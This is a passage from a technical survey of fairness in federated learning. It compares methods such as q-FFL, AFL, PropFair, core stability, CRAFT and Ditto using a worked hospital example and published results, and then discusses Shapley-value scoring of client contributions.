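| q-FFL, $q=5$ | 14.37 | 19.1 | 5.6 | 31.7 | 17.7 | 18.8 |
| AFL | 15.00 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 22.6 | 19.7 |

With $q=1$, C's effective weight at the solution is 28%, although it holds 5% of the records. This raises A's loss but lowers B's, because the model moves closer to B's best value of 12. Moving from 10.8 to 12.84 adds about 3.6 units of loss across A's records for every unit it removes from C's. The last steps towards equality, from 12.84 to 15, add more than 10 units for every unit removed, and they raise B's loss as well.

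The mean loss per record rises in every row of the table, while the mean loss per hospital falls by about a third. A claim that a method preserves average performance therefore means little unless it specifies whether the average is over records or clients.

Clients can't train on $F_k^{q+1}$ in the usual way, because it is not an average over examples that they can process batch by batch. Each value of $q$ would also need its own step size. Li and colleagues' algorithm, q-FedAvg, gets around both problems:

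1. The server selects clients at random, client $k$ with probability $p_k$, and sends them the model $w^t$.
2. Each selected client measures its loss $F_k(w^t)$ and trains as in FedAvg, which gives it a new copy $\bar w_k$.
3. The client computes $\Delta w_k=L(w^t-\bar w_k)$. Here $1/L$ is the step size that works well for $q=0$, so the operator has to tune it only once.
4. The client sends back $\Delta_k=F_k^q\,\Delta w_k$ and $h_k=qF_k^{q-1}\lVert\Delta w_k\rVert^2+LF_k^q$, with the losses taken at $w^t$.
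5. The server sets $w^{t+1}=w^t-\sum_k\Delta_k\big/\sum_k h_k$.

The factor $F_k^q$ gives clients with high losses more influence. The term $h_k$ reduces the step size where raising the loss to a power makes the objective curve more sharply. When $q=0$, the last step is a plain average of the model copies that clients return.

Across four datasets, q-FFL cut the variance of clients' accuracies by 45% on average, with about the same mean accuracy. Much of that reduction comes from the Vehicle dataset, in which sensors classify passing vehicles and the variance fell by 84%. Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients there rose from 43.0% to 69.9%, and the best-served tenth lost only 1.7 points. On the other three datasets, the variance fell by 27% to 35%. For a model trained on Shakespeare's plays, the worst-served tenth gained 2.4 points and the best-served tenth lost 3.9.

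Li and colleagues also tried selecting clients with equal probability. This made accuracy more even on the training data than q-FFL did, but less even on the test data. They suggest that fixed equal weights cause the model to overfit clients with very few examples, whereas q-FFL reduces a client's weight once its loss is small.

AFL and q-FFL date from 2019 and now serve mainly as baselines. In the tests from 2025 and 2026 described below, q-FFL performs much like FedAvg, and AFL often performs worse than both.

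### When the labels are wrong

A client can have a high loss because training gave it too little weight, or because its labels are wrong and no model could fit them. Extra weight helps only in the first case. Suppose that C's best value is 12, like B's, but errors in its recorded diagnoses add 60 to its loss whatever the model predicts. FedAvg would settle at 10.4, with a loss of 0.16 for A and 62.56 for C. AFL would move to 12, which would reduce C's loss by 4%, to 60, and multiply A's by 25, to 4.

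A method that favours clients with high losses can do serious harm if some clients' labels are unreliable. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Ditto* using TERM, a relative of q-FFL in which a client's weight grows exponentially with its loss. When they gave random labels to 20% of the clients in FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, TERM's accuracy for the remaining clients fell from 80.9% to 63.6%. The accuracy of ordinary averaging fell only from 80.4% to 77.3%.

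One reply is to compare each client's loss with the lowest loss it could have:

$$F_k(w)-\min_v F_k(v)$$

This excess loss excludes errors that no model can avoid. Minimising the highest excess loss in the noisy example gives $w=11$, where each of the three hospitals has a loss 1 above its minimum. *FOCUS* (2022) uses a version of excess loss to measure how fairly a federation treats its clients.

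Nobody knows the minimum loss. A client can estimate it by training its own model, but with few records that model will do badly on new data. The estimate will then be too high, and the shared model will seem to serve the client better than it does. If the client instead measures the minimum on its training data, the model may have memorised those records. The minimum is then close to zero, and a client with bad labels looks neglected again. Excess loss is probably a good remedy for large clients with noisy data, but it is much less dependable for small clients with unusual data.

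### Proportional fairness and core stability

Two ideas from the theory of bargaining and cooperation also avoid comparing one client's loss with another's. Both define client $k$'s utility as $u_k(w)=M-F_k(w)$, where the constant $M$ exceeds the client's largest possible loss.

Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues study proportional fairness, which looks at relative changes. A model with utilities $u_k^*$ is proportionally fair if no other achievable utilities $u_k$ offer an average percentage gain:

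$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\frac{u_k-u_k^*}{u_k^*}\le 0$$

PropFair, a method from Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, maximises $\sum_k p_k\log(M-F_k(w))$, where $p_k$ is client $k$'s weight and its utility is a constant $M$ minus its loss $F_k(w)$. With two equally weighted clients, a change that raises one client's utility by 2% and lowers the other's by 1% counts as an improvement. The logarithm makes a given gain count for more when a client's utility is low, and it falls without limit as utility approaches zero, so no client ends up with almost none. If the set of achievable utilities is convex, the result is the bargaining solution John Nash proposed in 1950. The researchers report a good balance between average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients.

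For the hospitals, $M=100$ is a natural choice if $w$ must lie between 10 and 20, since no hospital's loss can then exceed 100. PropFair then gives $w$ of about 11.7, with losses of 2.9, 0.1 and 69. A's loss is much lower than under q-FFL with $q=1$. A larger $M$ makes the percentage differences between clients smaller and moves the solution back towards FedAvg's, so the operator's choice of $M$ also determines how much fairness PropFair provides.

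Core stability is about groups of clients that might do better by themselves. As Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, define it, a model $w$ is core-stable if there is no group $S$ of the $n$ clients and no other model $w'$ such that

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,u_k(w')\ge u_k(w)\quad\text{for every client } k \text{ in } S,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one of them. The factor $|S|/n$ means that a small group has a valid complaint only if its members could gain a lot. Applied to single clients, the definition guarantees each one at least $1/n$ of its best possible utility. Applied to all clients together, it rules out any model that someone could improve on without making anyone worse off.

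With $M=100$, FedAvg's solution for the hospitals, 10.8, is not core-stable because it gives C a utility of 15.4, less than a third of the 100 C could get from its own model. The q-FFL solution with $q=1$ gives C 48.7 and AFL's gives it 75, and both are core-stable. Core stability therefore rules out the worst treatment of C but still allows a wide range of solutions. It also weakens as federations grow, since it guarantees a phone in a federation of 1,000 only a thousandth of its best utility.

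Chaudhury and colleagues present core stability as protection against noisy clients. In a version of their example, two clients have clean data and the third has noisy data that no model fits. One model gives losses of 1, 1 and 1,000, and another gives 10, 10 and 900. FedAvg and AFL would both select the second model. Chaudhury and colleagues consider the first fairer, because the noisy client is only slightly worse off and the other two are far better off. They argue that the second model is not core-stable, since the two clean clients would gain by leaving.

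But under their definition, the clean clients' complaint is valid only if $\tfrac23(M-1)\ge M-10$, which means that $M$, the largest loss a model could give them, is at most 28. If $M$ is 100, going from a loss of 1 to 10 reduces their utility by only 9%, so they have no valid complaint. A later method, Rank-Core-Fed, avoids the choice of $M$. According to Mukhtiar and colleagues, it relies on how each client ranks the possible models, not on the size of the utilities.

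Chaudhury and colleagues proposed CoreFed, an algorithm that maximises the product of the clients' utilities. They proved that it finds a core-stable model when the losses are convex and an approximately core-stable one for smooth neural networks. In their experiments, CoreFed came closer to core stability than FedAvg and had similar accuracy.

### Penalising variance, and levelling down

If fairness means low variance, the server can penalise variance directly. Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025), in *FAIRVAR*, tested two such penalties. Write $\bar F$ for the average loss over the $n$ clients, each counted equally. FairLoss minimises

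$$\bar F(w)+\frac{\beta}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(F_k(w)-\bar F(w)\right)^2$$

and FairGrad, which is new in their paper, minimises

$$\bar F(w)+\frac{\gamma}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left\lVert\nabla F_k(w)-\nabla\bar F(w)\right\rVert^2$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the penalty.

If fairness is measured only by variance, making some clients worse off can count as an improvement, which is known as the levelling-down objection. The hospitals' losses are most even at $w\approx15.3$, where they are 27.9, 10.8 and 22.2. The highest loss there is worse than under AFL. B's loss has also risen from 9 to 10.8, and that rise by itself counts as an improvement because it lowers the variance.

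The effect can be starker in neural networks. *CRAFT* (Wang, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) compared FedAvg with FedMGDA+, an older method that looks for updates that lower every client's loss. On CIFAR-10, FedMGDA+ was slightly fairer if judged only by the standard deviation of accuracy across clients, which was 19.3 points against 19.5 for FedAvg. But its average accuracy was 23.5%, against 35.6% for FedAvg. Accuracy was also lower for both the best-served tenth of clients (61.2% against 72.7%) and the worst-served tenth (zero against 1.5%).

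Kharaghani and colleagues respond with a definition of fairness that compares variance only among models whose average loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable. For the hospitals, the equally weighted average loss is lowest at $w=14$, and with $\varepsilon=1$ the most even model allowed is $w=15$. This tolerance rules out a model that is useless to everyone, but it protects only the average and not any particular client. The safest practice is to report the mean accuracy and the worst-served clients' accuracy alongside the variance.

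Unlike the loss penalty, the gradient penalty has no effect in the hospital example, because the differences between the hospitals' gradients are the same at every value of $w$. With equal weights, the model stays at 14 however large $\gamma$ is. In a neural network, those differences vary with the parameters, so the penalty steers training towards models at which the clients' gradients are more alike. If the clients' data come from one distribution, neither penalty should have much effect. FedISM, which Mukhtiar and colleagues describe, similarly evens out how sharply each client's loss rises when the parameters change slightly.

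In FairGrad, each client receives the model and the average gradient from the previous round, takes a step that lowers its own loss plus the penalty, and returns its updated model and its gradient. A variant, FairGrad*, uses the current round's average gradient, which is more exact but requires more communication. The table lists some of the results as mean accuracy in per cent, followed by the variance across clients. A lower $\alpha$ means more skewed labels. AAggFF is a recent method that adjusts clients' weights from round to round.

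| Method | CIFAR-100, $\alpha=0.05$ | Tiny ImageNet, $\alpha=0.5$ | CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 67.0 / 0.88 | 59.4 / 0.44 | 90.3 / 1.16 |
| AFL | 57.5 / 4.94 | 55.2 / 1.69 | 93.5 / 1.30 |
| q-FFL | 66.4 / 0.90 | 59.7 / 0.47 | 90.1 / 1.14 |
| AAggFF | 66.8 / 0.93 | 59.7 / 0.49 | 90.5 / 1.01 |
| FairLoss | 66.5 / 0.81 | 59.5 / 0.46 | 90.4 / 1.14 |
| FairGrad | 68.9 / 0.82 | 60.0 / 0.44 | 92.2 / 0.73 |
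| FairGrad* | 69.2 / 0.79 | 62.8 / 0.36 | 90.6 / 1.12 |

The gradient penalty usually improved accuracy by a few points, but its effect on variance was inconsistent. On Tiny ImageNet at $\alpha=0.1$, FairGrad* was four points more accurate than FedAvg but had slightly higher variance. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, nearly all the methods performed alike. AFL's variance on CIFAR-100 was more than five times FedAvg's, which is consistent with the warnings about applying AFL to many small clients.

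In these results, FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 69.4% at $\alpha=0.5$ to 90.3% at $\alpha=0.05$ as clients' labels become more skewed, whereas a single shared model normally gets worse. The clients had probably trained the model further on their own data before the test, and that data is easy to fit when it has only one or two labels. If so, the results are for partly personalised models. The experiments also used only images and had every client train in every round.

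### Resolving conflicts between updates

Wang and colleagues keep the same objective but change how the server combines updates. Let $g_k$ be client $k$'s update, the model it received minus the copy it returned, and let $g$ be the combined update that the server subtracts from the model. The two conflict if their inner product $\langle g_k,g\rangle$ is negative, in which case even a small step is likely to raise client $k$'s loss. Averaging can easily produce such conflicts because a large client can outweigh a small one.

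Their method, CRAFT, looks for a combined update that has a positive inner product with every client's update. The server first scales each $g_k$ to length one and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $U$. It then requires $Ug=\rho$, where $\rho$ lists the clients' shares of the data in that round, all of them positive. A network has far more parameters than there are clients, so many updates usually meet this requirement. CRAFT takes the one closest to the previous round's update, $\hat g$, also scaled to length one:

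$$g=\hat g+U^{\dagger}(\rho-U\hat g)$$

The pseudoinverse $U^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest correction that works. The server computes the correction separately for each layer, so that a severe conflict in one layer does not spoil the others. Clients send only what they send in FedAvg.

For example, suppose two clients hold 80% and 20% of the data, and their scaled updates are $(1,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$. The weighted average is $(0.68,0.16)$, whose inner product with the smaller client's update is $-0.28$. CRAFT's update is $(0.8,0.85)$, whose inner products with the two clients' updates are 0.8 and 0.2, so both clients gain, though the smaller one gains less.

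With a single parameter, no combined update can help both A and C when $w$ is between 10 and 20, because A improves only if $w$ falls and C improves only if it rises. CRAFT can find updates that help every client, but once none are left, it provides no rule for choosing between A and C. That choice still requires an objective such as AFL's or q-FFL's.

Wang and colleagues tested CRAFT with 1,000 clients and very skewed labels ($\alpha=0.1$). Ten clients trained in each round of the FEMNIST tests, and 100 in each round of the CIFAR-10 tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation (SD) across clients in points. FedFV removes the conflicting parts of updates before averaging them, and FedLF resolves conflicts layer by layer. ConFIG is CRAFT without the layers or the previous round's update. FedAvgM, which is not designed for fairness, adds momentum to FedAvg by carrying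 part of each update over to the next round.

| Method | FEMNIST mean | Worst tenth | SD | CIFAR-10 mean | Worst tenth | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 57.0 | 30.5 | 13.6 | 35.6 | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| AFL | 54.8 | 30.1 | 13.7 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| q-FedAvg | 55.5 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 35.2 | 1.9 | 19.1 |
| FedFV | 48.9 | 24.6 | 14.4 | 42.1 | 7.8 | 19.4 |
| FedLF | 42.6 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 50.1 | 14.9 | 20.8 |
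| FedAvgM | 65.5 | 40.8 | 12.5 | 46.3 | 4.0 | 24.1 |
| ConFIG | 60.0 | 33.3 | 13.6 | 52.5 | 14.6 | 21.1 |
| CRAFT | 70.6 | 47.4 | 11.5 | 80.6 | 47.9 | 15.9 |

CRAFT leads on every measure, and by a very wide margin on CIFAR-10, probably in part because it trains faster. The CIFAR-10 comparison stops after 500 rounds. FedAvg had reached only 35.6% by then, so some of the slower methods were probably still far from finished. The FEMNIST results support this explanation, because FedAvgM's momentum helped the worst-served clients more than any of the older fairness methods did. When a model is poorly trained, better training may be the most effective way to help those clients.

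Without CRAFT's two additions to ConFIG, the separate layers and the previous round's update, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 46.2% and 69.8% respectively. With only 10 clients per round, the full method reached 41.7%, against 26.0% for FedAvg. The requirement covers only the clients that train in that round, and because $\rho$ follows dataset size, a client with little data is guaranteed only a small gain. Wang and colleagues suggest that future versions could base $\rho$ on clients' losses or on fairness requirements instead.

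### A separate model for each client

Ditto, the method that gives Li, Hu and colleagues' paper its title, keeps the shared model and adds a personal one for each client. Client $k$'s personal model $v$ minimises

$$F_k(v)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v-w\rVert^2$$

where $w$ is the shared model. The second term keeps $v$ close to $w$. With $\lambda=0$ the client trains alone, and as $\lambda$ grows its model approaches the shared one.

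With $\lambda=2$ and $w=10.8$, each hospital's personal model lies halfway between $w$ and its own best value. C's model is 15.4 and its loss is 21.2, lower than the 25 it has under AFL. A's loss falls to 0.16 and B's to 0.36. Each loss is a quarter of what it was under $w$, so C improves without making A or B worse off.

In each round, a client trains a copy of the shared model and returns it exactly as in FedAvg. It also takes a few steps on its personal model, which it never sends:

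$$v\leftarrow v-\eta\left(\nabla F_k(v)+\lambda(v-w)\right)$$

Ditto can use any method in place of FedAvg to train its shared model. Wang and colleagues replaced its averaging step with CRAFT, which raised mean accuracy by 6% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100.

C could apparently do better still by setting $\lambda=0$, which would bring its loss to zero. But the example assumes that C knows its own best value, and in practice it has to estimate it from 500 records. Li, Hu and colleagues worked out the best $\lambda$ for a model with one parameter. Suppose that clients' true best values have variance $\tau^2$, that single records have noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that each client has $n$ records. With no malicious clients, the best setting is

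$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\tau^2}$$

and it minimises both the average error and the spread of errors. A client should lean on the shared model when it has few records and rely on its own data when clients differ greatly. A client like C has few records and is also unusual. Because $\tau^2$ describes the whole federation, the formula would tend to pull C too close to the shared model. Clients can choose $\lambda$ by testing on records they have held back, but the smallest ones have too few for this. In the experiments, clients with fewer than four such records used a fixed value.

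On FEMNIST, Ditto's accuracy averaged 83.4% across clients, with a standard deviation of 9 points. The shared model averaged 80.4% with a standard deviation of 11 points, and standalone training averaged 62.8% with a standard deviation of 15. Ditto was also much more robust to bad labels than TERM. When half of the clients had random labels, accuracy for the others was 76.2% under Ditto, 72.7% under ordinary averaging and 56.2% under TERM.

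Much of the benefit seems to come from personalisation in general. Training the finished shared model a little further on each client's data gave 81.5% accuracy on FEMNIST. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the two approaches performed about the same, at 91.2% and 91.4%. A client needs its own data to benefit from either approach, so someone who has just installed an app gets only the shared model.

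### Grouping similar clients

Clustering is a compromise between training one model for everyone and training one for each client. The server groups clients whose data seem alike and trains a model for each group. *FOCUS* does this with soft clusters, in which a client can belong partly to several groups. In one experiment, some clients' pictures were upside down. FedAvg's excess loss for the worst affected of these clients was 2.74, and clustering reduced it to 0.44. Clients with upright pictures benefited too, because FedAvg's single model had to fit both orientations.

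Clustering can hurt small clients. If the server groups A with B and leaves C alone, the model for A and B settles at 10.3. A's loss falls to 0.10, but B's rises from 1.44 to 2.84. C had been pulling the shared model up towards B's best value, and without C the much larger A dominates.

Clustering can also leave a model with too little data. If single records have a standard deviation of 10, estimating a best value from $n$ records adds $100/n$ to the expected loss. For C, with 500 records, that is only 0.2, and a model of its own is clearly worth having. For a clinic with five records, the added loss would be 20. If that clinic's best value is 12, its loss under the shared model is 1.44, so it would be far worse off alone. Five records are also too few to show reliably which cluster it belongs in. Clustering is therefore most useful to unusual clients that have enough data, or enough similar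 partners, to support a model.

### Groups within a client

All of these methods treat a client as a single unit. Li and colleagues note that when each device belongs to one demographic group, even accuracy across devices approximates even accuracy across groups. That may hold for phones with one owner each, but it cannot hold for a hospital whose patients come from many groups. Applying AFL's minimax objective to demographic groups instead of clients would address this, but it would require knowing each person's group.

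Without such a step, raising accuracy for the worst-served client can widen the accuracy gap between groups within that client. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 400 men and 100 women, and the model is right for 300 of the men and 50 of the women. Its accuracy is 70%, the lowest in the federation. A fairness method then raises this to 80% by correcting the predictions for another 50 men. The hospital has caught up with the others, but accuracy is now 87.5% for men and still 50% for women, so the gap has grown from 25 points to 37.5.

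## Measuring what each client contributes

Collaborative fairness requires measuring each client's contribution. A federation can use the resulting scores to set rewards, weight clients' updates or choose clients for later rounds. Dataset size, the obvious measure, can be misleading. A hospital's 5,000 scans add little if another hospital has already supplied 50,000 of the same kind. Records with wrong labels increase the count but make the model worse. And 200 scans of a disease that no other hospital treats could be worth more than all the other scans combined. Clients also report their own dataset sizes, and *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) warns that they may not do so honestly once rewards depend on the reported sizes.

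The main alternative is to measure how much a client improves the model, but this improvement depends on which other clients are already participating.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in the early 1950s, deals with this by averaging over every possible set of other clients. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ clients, and let $v(S)$ be the accuracy, on a fixed test set, of a model trained by the clients in a coalition $S$. Client $i$'s value is

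$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

The bracket is client $i$'s marginal contribution, the accuracy it adds when it joins $S$. The fraction is the share of the $n!$ possible joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is client $i$'s average marginal contribution over all orders.

Suppose three clients can form these coalitions:

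| Coalition | None | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 84 | 82 | 74 | 86 |

The three clients can join in six orders. A comes first in two of them and adds 30 points each time. It adds 14 when it joins after B alone, 22 after C alone, and 12 in each of the two orders where it comes last. Its value is the average, $(30+30+14+22+12+12)/6=20$. The same calculation gives 11 for B and 5 for C.

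Two simpler scores use only part of this information. The first, leave-one-out, is the accuracy lost when one client leaves the full federation, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$. The second is how much each client improves the model by itself. *VARS-FL* (2026) uses a version of the second score, in which the server applies each client's update separately and records how much the loss falls on the server's validation data.

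| Score | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 11 | 5 | 36 |
| Leave-one-out | 12 | 4 | 2 | 18 |

The federation raised accuracy by 36 points, from 50% to 86%, and only the Shapley values add up to that gain. Because the clients' data overlap, scoring each client alone counts the shared part several times, and leave-one-out gives no client credit for it. If two clients held identical data, and either one alone could raise accuracy from 50% to 80%, leave-one-out would give both zero, while the Shapley value would give each 15 points.

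The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the following four axioms, as *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) notes. Efficiency requires the clients' values to add up to the total gain. Symmetry requires two clients to have the same value if they add the same amount to every coalition, which *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) calls "equal pay for equal contribution". The null player axiom gives zero to a client that adds nothing to any coalition. Additivity requires that if $v$ is the sum of two measures, each client's value under $v$ is the sum of its values under the two.

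The axioms treat each participant as a separate client, even if one owner controls several. If one of the two clients with identical data registered again under another name, the three identical participants would each have a value of 10. The owner of two of them would then have 20 instead of 15 without supplying anything new. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) cites similar work in which rewards based on the Shapley value led participants to split up their data.

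### Estimating the value during training

Each additional client doubles the number of coalitions. Counting the empty coalition, there are 8 with three clients, 1,024 with ten, and more than a million with twenty. Computing exact values would mean training a separate model for nearly every coalition, while leave-one-out needs only one extra model per client.

Most federated methods avoid retraining by working with the updates that clients have already sent. In each round, the server averages the updates from every possible subset of that round's clients to get the model each subset would have produced. It tests these models, calculates each client's Shapley value for the round and adds up the values over all rounds. The totals aren't quite the Shapley values that retraining would give, because every subset starts from a shared model that all the clients have helped to train. A client that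 the server leaves out of a subset in round 50 has still influenced the result through the first 49 rounds.

Round-based scores can still approximate true Shapley values closely. With nine clients and a dataset of skin images, *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between the two at the tenth round, compared with 0.74 for leave-one-out. But the server can't average arbitrary subsets of updates when secure aggregation hides the individual ones. The two scores the paper proposes for this case had correlations of about 0.86 and 0.87.

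Testing every subset also requires too much computation as the number of clients grows, so many methods sample a few random joining orders and average each client's marginal contributions. *GTG-Shapley* (2021), a widely used version, skips rounds in which the model hardly improves and samples orders so that every client comes early equally often. It also stops working through an order once the clients added so far perform about as well as the whole group, and gives the remaining clients zero for that order.

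Scores can also be unfair when only some clients train in each round. A client that the server did not select gets no credit for that round, so two clients with identical data can end up with different scores, which violates symmetry. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) treats the accuracies of all coalitions in all rounds as one table and estimates the entries that the server has not observed. The server can predict these from the observed entries because the table is approximately low-rank, meaning that a few patterns account for most of it. The paper proves that the scores satisfy symmetry and the null player axiom if the completed table is accurate.

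The cheapest scores need no test data at all. They measure the cosine similarity between a client's update $g_k$ and the combined update $g$:

$$\cos(g_k,g)=\frac{\langle g_k,g\rangle}{\lVert g_k\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between a client's update and the weighted average is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Take the two clients from the CRAFT example, with 80% and 20% of the data and updates of $(1,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$. The large client's similarity to the weighted average is 0.97 and the small client's is −0.40. The small client's negative score shows only that it disagrees with a client that has four times as much data, not that it is harmful.

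A similarity score can reflect little more than the size of a client's dataset. Pejo and colleagues tested one on five clients with very different amounts of data. A client with 51.1% of the data received 55.6% of the total score, and one with 6.1% received 5.4%. In FairEnergy, Marnissi and colleagues use another score that is easy to compute, the length of a client's update multiplied by the fraction of it that the client sends. A long update shows that the client's data differ from what the model has learned, but the cause could be rare cases or wrong labels.

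### Trajectory Shapley

A recent method combines Shapley values with a comparison of updates. Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, compare clients' updates with one that the server makes from its own validation data, so a client no longer scores well simply by agreeing with the majority. Their algorithm, FedTSV, also uses the scores to weight clients during training. Each round has these steps:

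1. Randomly selected clients train the model and return their updates, as in FedAvg.
2. The server trains its own copy for the same number of steps on its validation data. The change in the parameters is the reference update, $\Delta_{\text{val}}$.
3. For any coalition $S$ of the selected clients, let $\Delta_S$ be the plain average of their updates, or zero if $S$ is empty. The coalition's utility is

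$$v(S)=\left(1+\frac{\lVert\Delta_S-\Delta_{\text{val}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{val}}\rVert^2}\right)^{-1}$$

4. The server estimates each selected client's Shapley value for this utility from a random sample of orders.
5. It adds the result to the client's running total. Clients that did not train get nothing for the round.
6. It averages the clients' models with weights proportional to their running totals, counting negative totals as zero. If all the totals are zero or below, it weights the clients equally.

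The algorithm also keeps the denominator in step 3 from falling to zero. The utility is 1 when the average update matches the reference exactly, and ½ for the empty coalition. An update that points in the same direction as the reference but is twice as long also gets ½. The score therefore depends on the length of clients' updates as well as their direction, which could penalise clients that take more or larger steps than the server.

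Kuznetsov and Wang tested FedTSV on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which trained in each of 500 rounds. In each round, the server sampled 20 of the roughly 3.6 million possible orders of the ten clients. The validation set had 500 images. In one test, 50 clients had IID data, 30 had very skewed labels ($\alpha=0.1$) and 20 were malicious, with every label changed to another class. In the other, 25 had IID data, 25 had skewed labels and 50 were malicious.

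FedTSV had the highest final accuracy in both tests, ahead of FedAvg, leave-one-out and CGSV, an older method based on similarity to the average update. CGSV gave its largest weight to a malicious client and almost none to many honest ones. FedTSV gave all 20 malicious clients a weight of zero in the first test, but it also gave zero to many of the honest clients with skewed labels. Leave-one-out separated malicious from honest clients less sharply, but it gave most of the honest clients noticeable weight.

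Kuznetsov and Wang suggest that the honest clients with zero weight had added little. That may be true of this validation set, which the server drew at random from a dataset with equal numbers of all ten classes. A client with only one or two classes will usually send an update quite unlike the server's. FedTSV protects a model well from mislabelled data, but if rewards were based on it, many honest clients would receive nothing.

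### How much the scores vary

A score used to set a client's reward should not depend much on chance or on technical details of the training. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024) tested this in more than 20,000 training runs in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*. They divided four image datasets among three or five clients and calculated round-based Shapley values under eight aggregation rules, which are methods a server uses to combine updates. In some cases with three clients, changing the rule moved a client's share by half of the total reward. The difference between FedAvg and other rules was as much as 30% of the total.

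Some of this variation may be real, because different rules produce different models and a client can contribute more to one model than to another. But a client whose share depends on the rule has a reason to argue for the rule that gives it the largest share.

Geimer and colleagues treated each client's share of the data as its true contribution when judging which rule gave the best scores. This is more defensible than usual because their clients had different amounts of data but the same classes. It is still not the right standard for a Shapley value. The first thousand pictures usually improve a model more than the tenth thousand, so a client with ten times the data should normally have less than ten times the value.

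*FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026), a later remedy from the same researchers, has the server choose one of five aggregation rules at random in every round, repeats the whole training 30 times and averages the scores. The standard deviation between runs was at most a quarter of that between separate rules. Average scores were also closer to the clients' shares of the data in 33 of 36 settings, by up to 37%. However, mixing the rules within each run can be expected to make the runs more alike, and the average doesn't describe any one model that the federation might use. Thirty training runs may be practical for a few hospitals, but hardly for a network of phones.

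Pejo and colleagues tested whether contribution scores reflect known differences in data quality. Five clients had similar pictures from CIFAR-10, but the share of random labels varied by client, from none to all. The table gives each client's percentage of the total score, averaged over ten runs.

| Random labels | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, FedAvg | 21.5 | 21.3 | 20.6 | 19.3 | 17.3 |
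| Similarity, Krum | 18.8 | 19.0 | 19.2 | 21.9 | 21.2 |
| GTG-Shapley, FedAvg | 20.3 | 19.3 | 19.7 | 21.8 | 18.9 |
| GTG-Shapley, Krum | 19.4 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

Under FedAvg, similarity ranked the clients correctly, though a client with entirely random labels still received 17.3% of the total. Under Krum, the two noisiest clients scored highest. Krum adopts a single client's update, so similarity then measures how closely each client resembles that one, which was probably often a noisy client in these runs.

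GTG-Shapley failed to rank the clients correctly under either rule. With FedAvg, its scores had standard deviations of 2.5 to 5.7 points between runs, larger than most of the differences between clients. In the test with unequal amounts of data, every client scored between 18.7% and 21.9%, and the client with half of the data scored lowest. Pejo and colleagues interpret this to mean that GTG-Shapley measures quality and not quantity. The results with random labels make it more likely that it measured little of either at these settings.

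*Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used real health records to predict pancreatic cancer, with US states as the clients. It compared the contribution scores of three methods, one based on similarity and two on validation data, with the accuracy of each state's standalone model. A state's share of the data correlated more strongly with that accuracy than any of the three scores did. Standalone accuracy is a questionable target, since a state could have a good model of its own and still add nothing new. But the result suggests that an elaborate score isn't necessarily better than counting records.

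### Who chooses the test set

These experiments varied the training and kept the test data fixed, yet the choice of test data can change a client's score more than any of the technical choices. Suppose the accuracies in the three-client example come from common cases, and that only C has patients with a rare disease. On a test set of rare cases, every coalition without C is 50% accurate and every coalition with C is 90% accurate. C's Shapley value on that set is 40, and A and B have zero. By additivity, the values on a mixed test set are weighted averages of the values on the two kinds of case:

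| Rare cases in the test set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 11 | 5 |
| 5% | 19 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| 25% | 15 | 8.3 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 10 | 5.5 | 22.5 |

C becomes the top contributor once rare cases make up more than about 27% of the test set. All four axioms hold in every row, so they can't be used to decide which row is right. A test set that mirrors the population will contain few rare cases, so C will score low. That is reasonable if the federation wants the best average accuracy, but not if it wants a model that works for every kind of patient. Choosing the test set is much like choosing between FedAvg's objective and AFL's, but the server's operator may make this choice without anyone noticing, by testing on whatever data are at hand.

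Clients with rare data can also score low when the test set is unbiased. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, studied "Mavericks", clients that hold all or nearly all the examples of some class. Even under the assumption that the test data resembled the clients' combined data, a single Maverick's Shapley value was below average early in training and only about average later. This is probably because an update trained mostly on one class pushes the model towards predicting that class for every input, which at first loses more accuracy on the other classes than it gains on that one.

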